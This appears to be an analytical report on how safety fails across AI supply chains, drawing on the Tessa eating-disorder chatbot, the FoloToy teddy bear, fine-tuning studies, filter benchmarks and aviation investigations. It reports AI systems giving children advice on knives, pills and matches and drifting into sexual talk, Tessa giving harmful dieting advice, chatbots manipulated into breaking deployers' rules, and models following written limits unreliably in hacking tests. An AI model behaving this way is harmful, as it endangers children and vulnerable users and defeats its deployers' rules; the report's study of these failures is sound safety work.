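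A developer that runs a training service can screen the customer's examples, add its own safety examples and test the result before anyone uses it. Screening for harmful content would not have caught the Alpaca problem, because the data looked harmless. *DataShield* (2026) describes a more precise screen, which estimates how far each example would push a model towards complying with any request. Models trained on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores were safer than the original models. But any screening requires the developer to inspect customers' data, which may be confidential.

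When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the worst grade fell from 31.8 per cent to between 20 and 22 per cent, still far above the original 5.5 per cent.

Supporters of open access point to transparency, reproducible research and innovation, benefits that Chae and colleagues also acknowledge. Most of the evidence on lost safeguards exists because outsiders could download models, change them and compare the results. The same access allowed Han and Takahashi to build their patch, though they warn that publishing such patches could also help people who want to weaken a model.

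The case for restricting access to model weights is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard won't retest it, but a company that loses one by mistake would generally want to know. The developer can give that company its test questions and the reasons for its safeguards without withdrawing the weights. Fine-tuning through a developer's service also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the result. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, and the service returned the weakened model as an ordinary product. They reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, and the company may have added safeguards since.

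Open weights could even have prevented the accident at the hospital. If the licence had allowed the software firm to install its model on the hospital's machines, patients' records could have stayed on the hospital's network, and the privacy office would have had no reason to remove the medicine list.

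## Failures between model developers and deployers

A deployer can receive an unaltered model from a host that runs it correctly and still build a dangerous product. The deployer decides who talks to the model, for how long, under what standing instructions and with which tools, and the developer may never have tested that combination. The developer and deployer may also give the model conflicting instructions. Later, a supplier may change the model without telling the deployer, and users' reports of harm may never reach the organisation that could remove the cause.

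### The Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot for people with eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded it with a grant in 2018, and the company Cass, formerly X2AI, supplied the software, according to Gizmodo. WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reports that Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led a team that spent four years developing it. The team designed it for people who never receive treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft told KFF Health News that only a fifth of people with eating disorders get formal help.

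The researchers deliberately limited the version they tested to prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these users, Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR (2023). Prewritten replies can be unhelpful, but a clinician can read them all before launch.

In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. This let Tessa compose answers that no clinician had read. The researchers' evidence applied only to the older version, much as a parent model's test results apply only to the original weights.

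Futurism reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said Cass had neither consulted the charity nor had its permission. A NEDA statement in Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line* adds that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both statements came after the failure, when NEDA had good reason to distance itself from the change, so what it told reporters beforehand is better evidence. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*, a NEDA spokesperson still describes Tessa as a rule-based conversation that follows predetermined pathways. The people who spoke for NEDA therefore probably didn't know about the change, although Cass could have told somebody else there. The contract and any notice Cass sent in 2022 would help settle the question.

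A notice might not have been enough, because "enhanced question and answer feature" sounds like an improvement. A charity worker could easily have read the phrase without realising that the upgrade removed the main safeguard. Cass would have needed to write that Tessa could now compose its own replies.

Tessa's users may have changed as well. In spring 2023, NEDA was closing its human helpline. NEDA told Vice that Tessa was not a replacement, and Fitzsimmons-Craft called the chatbot an entirely different service, meant for prevention and early help. But people looking for the helpline on the website could find the chatbot instead. A helpline volunteer tried it with questions that callers often asked her, and told KFF Health News that it gave her unrelated links. Her test didn't reveal that Tessa had been upgraded, because a chatbot with prewritten replies also handles unexpected questions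 badly.

NEDA took its chatbot Tessa down after reports that it gave harmful advice. Several users told WMAR that its replies would have derailed their progress or could have been deadly. These comments describe harm that might have happened, so the incident may have been a near miss rather than an accident.

NEDA could probably have detected Tessa's change from prewritten to generated replies by asking the chatbot the same question ten times, because generated answers usually vary in wording. But staff who believed the replies were fixed had no reason to check.

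### The FoloToy teddy bear

In 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys to test how they handled dangerous and adult subjects. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) sets out the results. One toy couldn't keep an internet connection. Of the other three, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had the weakest safeguards. Its default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and owners could choose a different one on a website.

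In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence. But when Kumma was running on GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. When it was running on a model from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

PIRG also held conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, in which Kumma running GPT-4o discussed sexual subjects in growing detail and brought up new ones itself. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A companion toy encourages long conversations, so FoloToy was using the model in conditions where OpenAI knew its safeguards could be weaker.

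Miko 3, one of the other toys, usually retained nothing from one question to the next. This made it a duller companion but made conversations less likely to drift. The comparison suggests that a toy maker's design can make up for a weakness in the model. However, PIRG could not establish which model Miko 3 used, so the model may explain some of the difference.

PIRG found the hazard in tests by adults, before any known accident. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy appears to have acted on it before PIRG published its findings.

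### How OpenAI cut off the toy maker

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* reports that PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November 2025. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism.

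AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that Kumma was back on sale on FoloToy's website after a short interruption. According to the website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy later announced that it had completed a full week of review and testing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access. In late November, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the website where owners choose Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Neither company answered his questions. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have opened an account under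 another name, or may not be using GPT-5.1. It could also have bought access through a cloud company that resells OpenAI's models. OpenAI's account records might not show a resale, so OpenAI could be telling the truth even if the toy runs on its model.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) lists advice on lighting matches among the findings that preceded OpenAI's action, but PIRG had obtained the detailed instructions from Mistral's model, so the suspension could not have fixed this fault. FoloToy had to change the toy itself, and it seems to have done so, because PIRG reported on 12 December that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. But when Common Sense Media (2026) tested other AI toys, it judged 27 per cent of their replies unsuitable for children despite the makers' safeguards.

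### Conflicting rules and instructions

OpenAI gave toy makers contradictory rules. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, but its usage policies allowed other companies to put those models into children's products if they "keep minors safe". A company that makes a talking bear for six-year-olds can't follow both. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission with a similar question: why would OpenAI work with the toy company Mattel when its own guidance is that ChatGPT is not meant for young children?

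Google's rule is clearer, since it forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. Yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they ran on Gemini. When PIRG tried to sign up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automatic checks for harm to minors. Those checks may stop many bad products, but asking customers at sign-up what they planned to build would at least have given OpenAI a list of toy makers to warn about long conversations.

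Instructions can also conflict inside the product. Neumann and Singh describe how the developer sets basic limits on a model, the deployer adds rules for its business and the user adds preferences. Each of these can strengthen or weaken the others. Kumma's reply about matches looks like an example, because it told the child that matches were for grown-ups and then explained how to use one. FoloToy may have told the model both to be safe and to answer every question, but the model could also have produced this mixed reply without such instructions. To find out, an investigator would need to obtain FoloToy's standing instructions and repeat the question with each one removed in turn.

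### When the model can act

Kumma could only talk, but many deployers now connect models to tools that send messages, run programs or change records. The deployer's settings then determine whether a model's mistake has effects outside the conversation. Suppose the hospital lets its chatbot order repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist who must approve each order can catch a mistake, but if orders go straight to the pharmacy, a patient may receive the wrong tablets. The model is the same in both cases, and its developer may not know which setting the hospital chose.

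In the 2026 test breaches, developers and evaluators acted as deployers, since they wrote the instructions and controlled the tools. Anthropic's replays showed that some models follow written limits less reliably than others.

A limit on access applies whether or not the model remembers it. AISI's models needed the internet to download tools, but even AISI could have allowed only the websites that held those tools. The models would then have been less like real attackers. These were hacking tests, some with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often ordinary products fail in this way.

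Agents also make the supply chain harder to know in advance. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent may find and choose an outside service for its task while it works. If a hospital lets its chatbot do this, the chatbot could send a patient's question to a company that nobody at the hospital has assessed. A list of permitted services would prevent this, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

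### What builders check before choosing a model

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build products from existing models, who in this report's terms work for deployers and fine-tuners. The team contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them, plus five people from its own contacts. It discarded two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16. It then surveyed 86 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

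Only five of the 16 interviewees said they read about a model's risks before using it. Three said they checked what was in the datasets, and three said they worked out which subjects would be sensitive for their users. The more careful builders read research papers and test results, looked through samples of the data, or checked the model's files for malicious code. Eight relied to some extent on suppliers to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models, and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

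Testing was much more common once development had begun. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described it, but some only typed in a few questions and read the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that builders pay too little attention to risks at the start. This is plausible, but it is based on the interviews, because the survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Interviewees may also have made checks that they did not think to mention.

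In the survey, poor documentation and too few staff scored highest as obstacles, averaging 4.26 out of 5 each. About 85 per cent of respondents agreed that they lacked suitable tests, and one interviewee complained that published tests often had little to do with the project's tasks. 79 per cent agreed that unclear policies made their work harder. Another interviewee's company, for example, banned "untrusted" outside software without defining the word, so staff had to decide for themselves what it covered.

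The builders gave careless or unintended use by customers their lowest importance rating, though it was still high at 4.21 out of 5. Such use appeared in 30.9 per cent of the incident reports. Long conversations with Kumma, a toy bear, show why builders should consider early how customers will use a product. A toy maker can predict that a child will talk to a bear for an hour, but a general test of the model may contain only short exchanges.

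Few of these products were safety-critical, so the results may not apply to hospitals or aircraft makers. They are more relevant to small companies that add chatbots to their websites, and these companies are less likely to have a safety specialist who could make up for poor documentation.

### What existing filters would have caught

A deployer that can't check a model thoroughly may buy a filter to catch its mistakes. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well filters work on failures that had already happened. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, news sites and social media, and kept the 68 text conversations that had credible evidence, a published transcript of at least a significant part, and possible harm to the deployer. They wrote a corrected version of each so they could also count false alarms.

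False information was the most common hazard, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. Replies that lost track of the conversation accounted for about a tenth. In about another tenth, the system broke the deployer's rules, often because a user had manipulated it, for example into promising a free product.

| Filter | Unsafe conversations caught, out of 68 | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
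|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a list of hazards | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with the same list | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught more than any other dedicated filter but also flagged about half of the corrected conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues report a false positive rate of 40 per cent, but that figure is the share of its alarms that were false. A company that blocked every flagged reply would have annoyed its customers by blocking many acceptable replies.

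The general-purpose models did much better, partly because they received the whole conversation and a description of each hazard. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since the list of hazards came from the same incidents. Their training data may also have included accounts of some of the incidents. Using a large model to check every reply costs more and takes longer.

Filters often miss failures because they lack information that the deployer has. In one incident that Le Jeune and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about a discount. A general filter wouldn't flag a polite sentence about fares as offensive, and it can't detect that the sentence is false unless the airline supplies its rules. A model developer also needs those rules from the deployer to protect against this kind of error.

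The selection of incidents limits what the study can show, because companies keep many failures private and journalists prefer to report strange conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76 per cent of incidents to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to deliberate abuse and 9 per cent to technical faults. None of these categories covers a failed handoff between developer and deployer, so the figures can't show how often one contributed.

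### Reports that never reach the developer

Suppose the emergency doctor who treats the patient's ulcer asks where she got the advice. He may record a drug interaction and never mention the chatbot. If he does mention it, the hospital has to tell the software firm, which then has to work out whether the original model's developer needs to know. The developer hears nothing if the doctor, the hospital or the firm doesn't pass the report on.

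Builders often don't collect such reports. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, collecting users' feedback about failures had the lowest average score of any practice, at 2.86 out of 4, and 12.8 per cent of respondents never did it. Some regarded it as another department's job. Several open-source developers released their software as is and rarely looked at feedback afterwards. A builder who does collect complaints may respond by changing a few instructions in the product, which doesn't help the model developer's other customers.

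Le Jeune and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the incidents they reviewed led to no change in the deployed system. Some incidents may have been too minor to need one. But all of them were public, so even a published complaint often has no visible effect on the product.

In the FoloToy case, the report reached OpenAI because PIRG contacted it directly and then published the findings. A parent would probably have complained to the company that sold the bear. A developer that runs its own model can also look for problems in its customers' traffic, as OpenAI says it does, but one that publishes its model's weights never sees the conversations and depends entirely on other people's reports. It therefore has more reason to tell deployers where to send reports and what a useful report contains.

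### Do developers withhold information or do deployers ignore it?

Deployers have good evidence that developers tell them too little. Builders rated no obstacle higher than poor documentation, and many model cards lack safety details. Tessa is a stronger example if NEDA's account is right, because NEDA could not have acted on a change that its supplier never told it about.

Developers can reply that deployers neglect freely available information. OpenAI had published its age limit and its warning about long conversations months before Kumma's failure became public. Only a minority of the interviewees described reading about a model's risks before using it, and some trusted a famous name instead. The survey may also overstate developers' fault, because it asked builders about their difficulties, and people tend to notice others' failings more readily than their own.

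Neither claim explains all the evidence. Tessa's problem was apparently a lack of information, while FoloToy could have read OpenAI's warning and tested an hour-long conversation before selling the bear. But OpenAI also sent toy makers mixed messages, and a small company can't work out how long a conversation will stay safe from a general warning that safeguards may weaken. A firm without a safety specialist may also not know how to test for the problem. A developer could make the warning easier to use by attaching a sample conversation and stating when its own model began to fail.

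## Estimating the risk from shared suppliers and missing checks

Tessa's upgrade affected one charity's users, and Kumma's conversations affected one company's customers. A fault can reach many more products if several companies use the same supplier, and it can last longer if each company expects another to check for it. No published data are good enough to estimate these risks for AI products, so the three calculations below use invented figures to show which facts matter most.

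### Four developers with one supplier

Suppose four developers each have a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, one developer's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that all four fail in the same year is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each developer's failures come from a supplier that all four use, and that a fault at this supplier always makes all four fail. Each developer still fails in 1 year out of 100. The supplier has a fault in 1 year out of 1,000, so the chance that all four fail in the same year is about 0.001, which is 100,000 times the first figure.

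No developer could see the difference in its own records. The chance that at least one developer fails in a year drops slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7 per cent, because some failures now coincide. The risk falls on those who rely on one developer's model to work when another's doesn't, such as a hospital that keeps a second chatbot in reserve.

The assumption that a fault always reaches everyone is more accurate for some suppliers than others. It is close to the truth for a bad software update like the one the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, but Irregular's open connection led to breaches in only a tiny proportion of test runs. If each supplier fault makes each developer fail only half the time, the supplier must have twice as many faults to account for the same tenth of failures. The chance that all four fail together is then 0.002 × 0.5⁴, or 0.000125, which is still 12,500 times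 the figure for independent failures. The supplier's share of failures can also be much smaller than a tenth. If it caused one failure in 1,000 and its faults always reached everyone, it would still make a joint failure about 1,000 times more likely.

A shared supplier can also make accidents rarer, because a specialist may do the work better than four separate teams. If using the supplier halved every developer's failure rate, there would be half as many failures, but a larger share of them would happen together. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse four simultaneous failures are than four separate ones.

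The industry map by Cen and colleagues links Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A mistake in Scale AI's instructions to its workers could in principle affect models at all four. But the map doesn't show whether the companies received similar data, or whether any of them would have caught the mistake.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can also fail together even when outsiders can't identify a shared supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models in its largest dataset and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, so the problem may grow as models improve.

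In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. Shared ancestry would explain this, but test answers alone can't prove it. A buyer who used one model as a backup for the other would have gained almost no extra protection.

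Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no method of choosing among their answers, such as a majority vote, could have scored above 94.8 per cent.

Researchers usually measure shared errors by comparing models two at a time. From those comparisons, Chen would have expected all the models to fail together on only about 2 per cent of the problems. Pairwise comparisons can't determine how often all the models fail together, as a test with three models and four questions shows.

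| Question | Models that fail in the first group | Models that fail in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In both groups, every model fails two questions and every pair shares exactly one failure. But the three models in the first group never all fail the same question, while those in the second all fail one question in four. A company that relies on three models to check one another needs to know which kind of group it has.

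Chen's figure of 5.2 per cent comes from only 17 such problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong on the same problem.

The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. But if three careful forecasters all give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, they share the same large error without necessarily having made a mistake. Some of the models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in training.

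Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This figure follows from an average correlation of 0.68 between the agents' errors: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. The ten agents together were no more accurate than one agent alone.

Long before language models, Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, and John Knight had programmers write the same program separately. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also had many failures in common. In another experiment it cites, a majority vote among five models' programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would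 have allowed. A company that uses one model to write code and another to check it should therefore expect some benefit, but much less than multiplying the two models' failure rates would suggest.

All these studies count wrong answers on tests, and most wrong answers harm nobody. The studies are good evidence against treating models from different companies as independent, but they can't give the probability of a joint accident.

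### When protection depends on a partner

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether an airline has enough reason to screen its baggage when a bomb could also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. Two companies in an AI supply chain can face a similar choice. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *c* is what protection costs each company.
- *p* is the chance that an unprotected company suffers an accident through its own fault.
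- *q* is the chance that an unprotected partner passes on a fault that causes an accident at the company.
- *L* is the loss from an accident.

Protection removes a company's own faults, so the company can't pass them on, but it does not remove faults that arrive from the partner.

If the partner has protection, the company can pay *c* to protect itself or accept an expected loss of *pL*. Protection saves it money when *c* < *pL*.

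If the partner has no protection, the company still faces an expected loss of *qL* after paying *c*. Without protection, it expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because the model counts only one loss, so a partner's fault adds nothing if the company's own fault has already caused an accident. Protection is worth paying for when

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*,

which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

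With *p* and *q* both at 0.2 and *L* at 1,000, the two thresholds are 160 and 200. At a cost of 180, which lies between them, the company's expected cost depends on its partner.

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Company protects | 180 | 380 |
| Company doesn't protect | 200 | 360 |

Each company does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, or outcomes that neither company can improve by changing its own choice. Either both protect, at a cost of 180 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 360 each. Two sensible companies can stay in the worse outcome because each expects the other to do nothing.

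If protection cost less than 160, each company would protect itself whatever the other did. If it cost more than 200, neither would, although both would be better off if they both did, as long as the cost was below 360.

The thresholds differ because the calculation counts only one loss, even if a company has two accidents. Kunreuther and Heal defend this for a catastrophe, since it makes little difference to an airline whether one bomb or two destroyed its aircraft. But a chatbot that injures two patients does more harm than one that injures one. If a second accident costs as much as the first, both thresholds become 200, and a company should spend the 180 whatever its partner does.

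The result also changes if protection covers faults from outside the firm. Most airlines had no time to inspect transferred bags, but a software firm can test a model before using it. If 180 paid for checks on the firm's own work and on everything it received, a firm with an unprotected partner would compare 180 with 360 and buy the checks. A firm would then have more reason to buy checks when its partner had none. Kunreuther and Heal find the same pattern with vaccines, which are worth more to a person whose neighbours haven't had them.

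The number of partners also matters, because a developer can send the same faulty model to every customer. In this respect, an AI model resembles a computer virus more than a bomb, which explodes only once. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, with the figures above, having four unprotected partners instead of one would lower the first threshold from 160 to about 82. A company with many unprotected partners would therefore buy protection only if it were very cheap.

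Finally, the two companies are identical in this calculation, but faults in a supply chain travel mainly downstream. A model developer may face little risk from a hospital's mistakes and may ignore the hospital's losses when it decides how much to spend on protection. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a company liable for the harm it passes on would pay for protection that costs less than (*p* + *q*)*L*, or 400 here. But to hold the company liable, somebody has to prove where the fault came from. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, forensic experts took many months to identify the bag that held the bomb and trace its route.

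### When a second check makes people less careful

Adding a second checker can let more faults through if each checker relaxes because the other is there. Suppose two people check for faults and their mistakes are independent. If each catches 90 per cent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each relaxes and catches only 65 per cent, they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent that one careful person would miss.

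The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Many experts wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sagan warned that adding them could increase the risk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: errors can affect all the guards at once, people may leave the work to others, and people may overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three. A simulation can only show that such effects are possible under its assumptions, not that real guards behave this way.

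A second check can also help even if it makes both checkers much less careful. Each would have to go from catching 90 per cent of errors to below about 68 per cent before the pair did worse than one careful person. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument shows the need to think carefully about numbers, but not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. This seems right for AI products as well. A hospital should not refuse a second test because the first laboratory might relax, but it should avoid telling either laboratory that the other will catch what it misses.

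Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than laziness. Suppose two checkers each catch 90 per cent of faults, but half of the faults each one misses are of a kind that neither can detect. Together they miss about 5.3 per cent, more than five times the 1 per cent that independent checkers would miss, even if they work just as hard.

### Evidence that people leave checks to others

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about how they saw their responsibility for harm. The participants came from North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They generally accepted that AI could cause harm but thought that preventing it was somebody else's job, usually at an earlier or later stage of the supply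 chain.

Their position in the chain affected the reasons they gave. People far upstream tended to see their tools as neutral. One compared himself to the maker of a machine that produces pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who had built translation demonstrations from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the software he had used. He expected any later engineer to know about bias and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, the technical lead at a virtual reality company wanted program managers to deal with customers so that he didn't have to.

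This separation also kept knowledge from the people who needed it. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data. At another company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a researcher who talked to customers thought he might have had something to add.

Some participants did take responsibility, mostly when they knew the users or feared for their reputation. A team developing a body scanner tried it on themselves and discussed how it felt. Another team kept postponing a project to track garment workers until the client gave up.

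Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Their evidence supports this, but several participants also described simpler pressures, such as having no time for the work or fearing the loss of customers. The sample was small, included only one woman and relied partly on the researchers' own contacts. Gao and colleagues later interviewed builders who trusted their suppliers' precautions, which also supports the modularity explanation.

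Both sets of interviews show that people leave checks to others, but not how many faults get through as a result. Neither set tested whether people become less careful when they learn that someone else is checking.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, shows how serious the result can be in another industry. A refurbishment had covered the tower in combustible cladding. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, many of those involved in the refurbishment made errors, at many points. The project needed building control approval, which should have ensured that somebody found and corrected any errors in the design or materials before work started, but it failed to do so.

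Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the report's description of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" among those responsible. Blaming one another after the fire doesn't show that the organisations relied on one another before it, so this is weaker evidence than the failed approval. The report also found dishonesty and greed, so Grenfell was not simply a case of well-meaning organisations misunderstanding who would check. It is still a strong reason not to assume that several organisations and an official approval amount to several independent checks.

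### What nobody has measured for AI

Some of the missing figures need only be rough, because the danger from a shared supplier is large whether the supplier causes a tenth of failures or a thousandth. The decision about protection is more sensitive to the exact figures, because raising the cost of protection from 150 to 210 moves the companies from always protecting themselves to never doing so.

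| Quantity | Closest evidence so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers' failures that come from a shared supplier | Cen and colleagues' map of links | Accident records that identify the supplier behind each fault |
| Chance that a supplier's fault reaches each customer | The test breaches at four developers | The number of Irregular's customers and test runs that had the open connection |
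| How often different models cause the same accident | Chen's mathematics problems and similar tests | Comparisons of harmful answers in real products |
| Chance that a company causes an accident itself or receives a fault from a partner (*p* and *q*) | A few published breach rates | Separate rates for companies with and without protection |
| Cost of protection and size of the loss (*c* and *L*) | The cost of individual tests | The full cost of protection, and losses that fall on patients or other outsiders |
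| Change in a checker's care when somebody else also checks | Interviews about responsibility | An experiment that counts missed faults |

The last of these would be fairly easy to measure. A company could plant known faults in a copy of its product and ask a group of reviewers to find them, telling a randomly chosen half that another team would check the product afterwards. The difference in the share of faults each half found would replace the invented fall from 90 to 65 per cent with a measured one, at least for that company's reviewers.

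## How AI handoff failures compare with those in other industries

Most of what the public knows about AI accidents comes from the companies involved, which decide what to count and publish. In older industries, official investigators have traced faults through several companies, and their reports help separate what is new about AI handoffs from what engineers have seen many times before.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

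On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. The passengers had left, but a firefighter received minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the battery's supply chain in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire, Japan Airlines Boeing 787-8, JA829J* (2014). Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the aircraft's power conversion system. Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to design and make the batteries. Boeing remained responsible for showing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the whole system was safe.

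Each battery had eight cells. In Boston, a short circuit inside one cell made it overheat, and the heat spread to the other seven. Boeing had not considered this kind of spread in its safety analysis. It had estimated that a cell would vent (burst and release its contents) about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the 787s in service had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

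The test results passed up the supply chain gave Boeing less protection than they appeared to. GS Yuasa had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions it could face in service, and the battery it tested differed from the final design. The hospital's doctors made a similar mistake when they relied on their trial of a model their patients never used.

In tests after the fire, the safety laboratory UL caused short circuits in single cells. In one test, the cell reached about 66°C after 5 seconds and 260°C after 27 seconds. UL also found that the battery's sensors gave poor warning because they measured the temperature of two metal bars connecting the cells, which were cooler than the cells and warmed up later.

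FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB, investigating a battery fire on a Boeing 787, found weak oversight at every level: the FAA's of Boeing, Boeing's of Thales, and Thales's of GS Yuasa. At GS Yuasa's factory, investigators saw welding that could leave stray material in the cells and an inspection that could not reliably detect it. The NTSB wanted Boeing to oversee its suppliers' suppliers as well as its direct suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014). AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) adds that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to choose and justify the key assumptions in a safety assessment.

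The FAA grounded the aircraft for about three months. Boeing changed the battery design so that one failed cell would be less likely to set off the others. It also put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents smoke out of the aircraft through a duct and is useful whatever makes a cell fail.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards, but all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

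The NTSB reconstructed the aircraft's history in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Boeing's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had made the door plug in Malaysia and bolted it into the fuselage in Kansas. On 1 September 2023, the day after the fuselage reached Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle, Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed the rivets, so Spirit's staff at Renton had to replace them. But only Boeing's staff could open a finished part to give Spirit's staff access.

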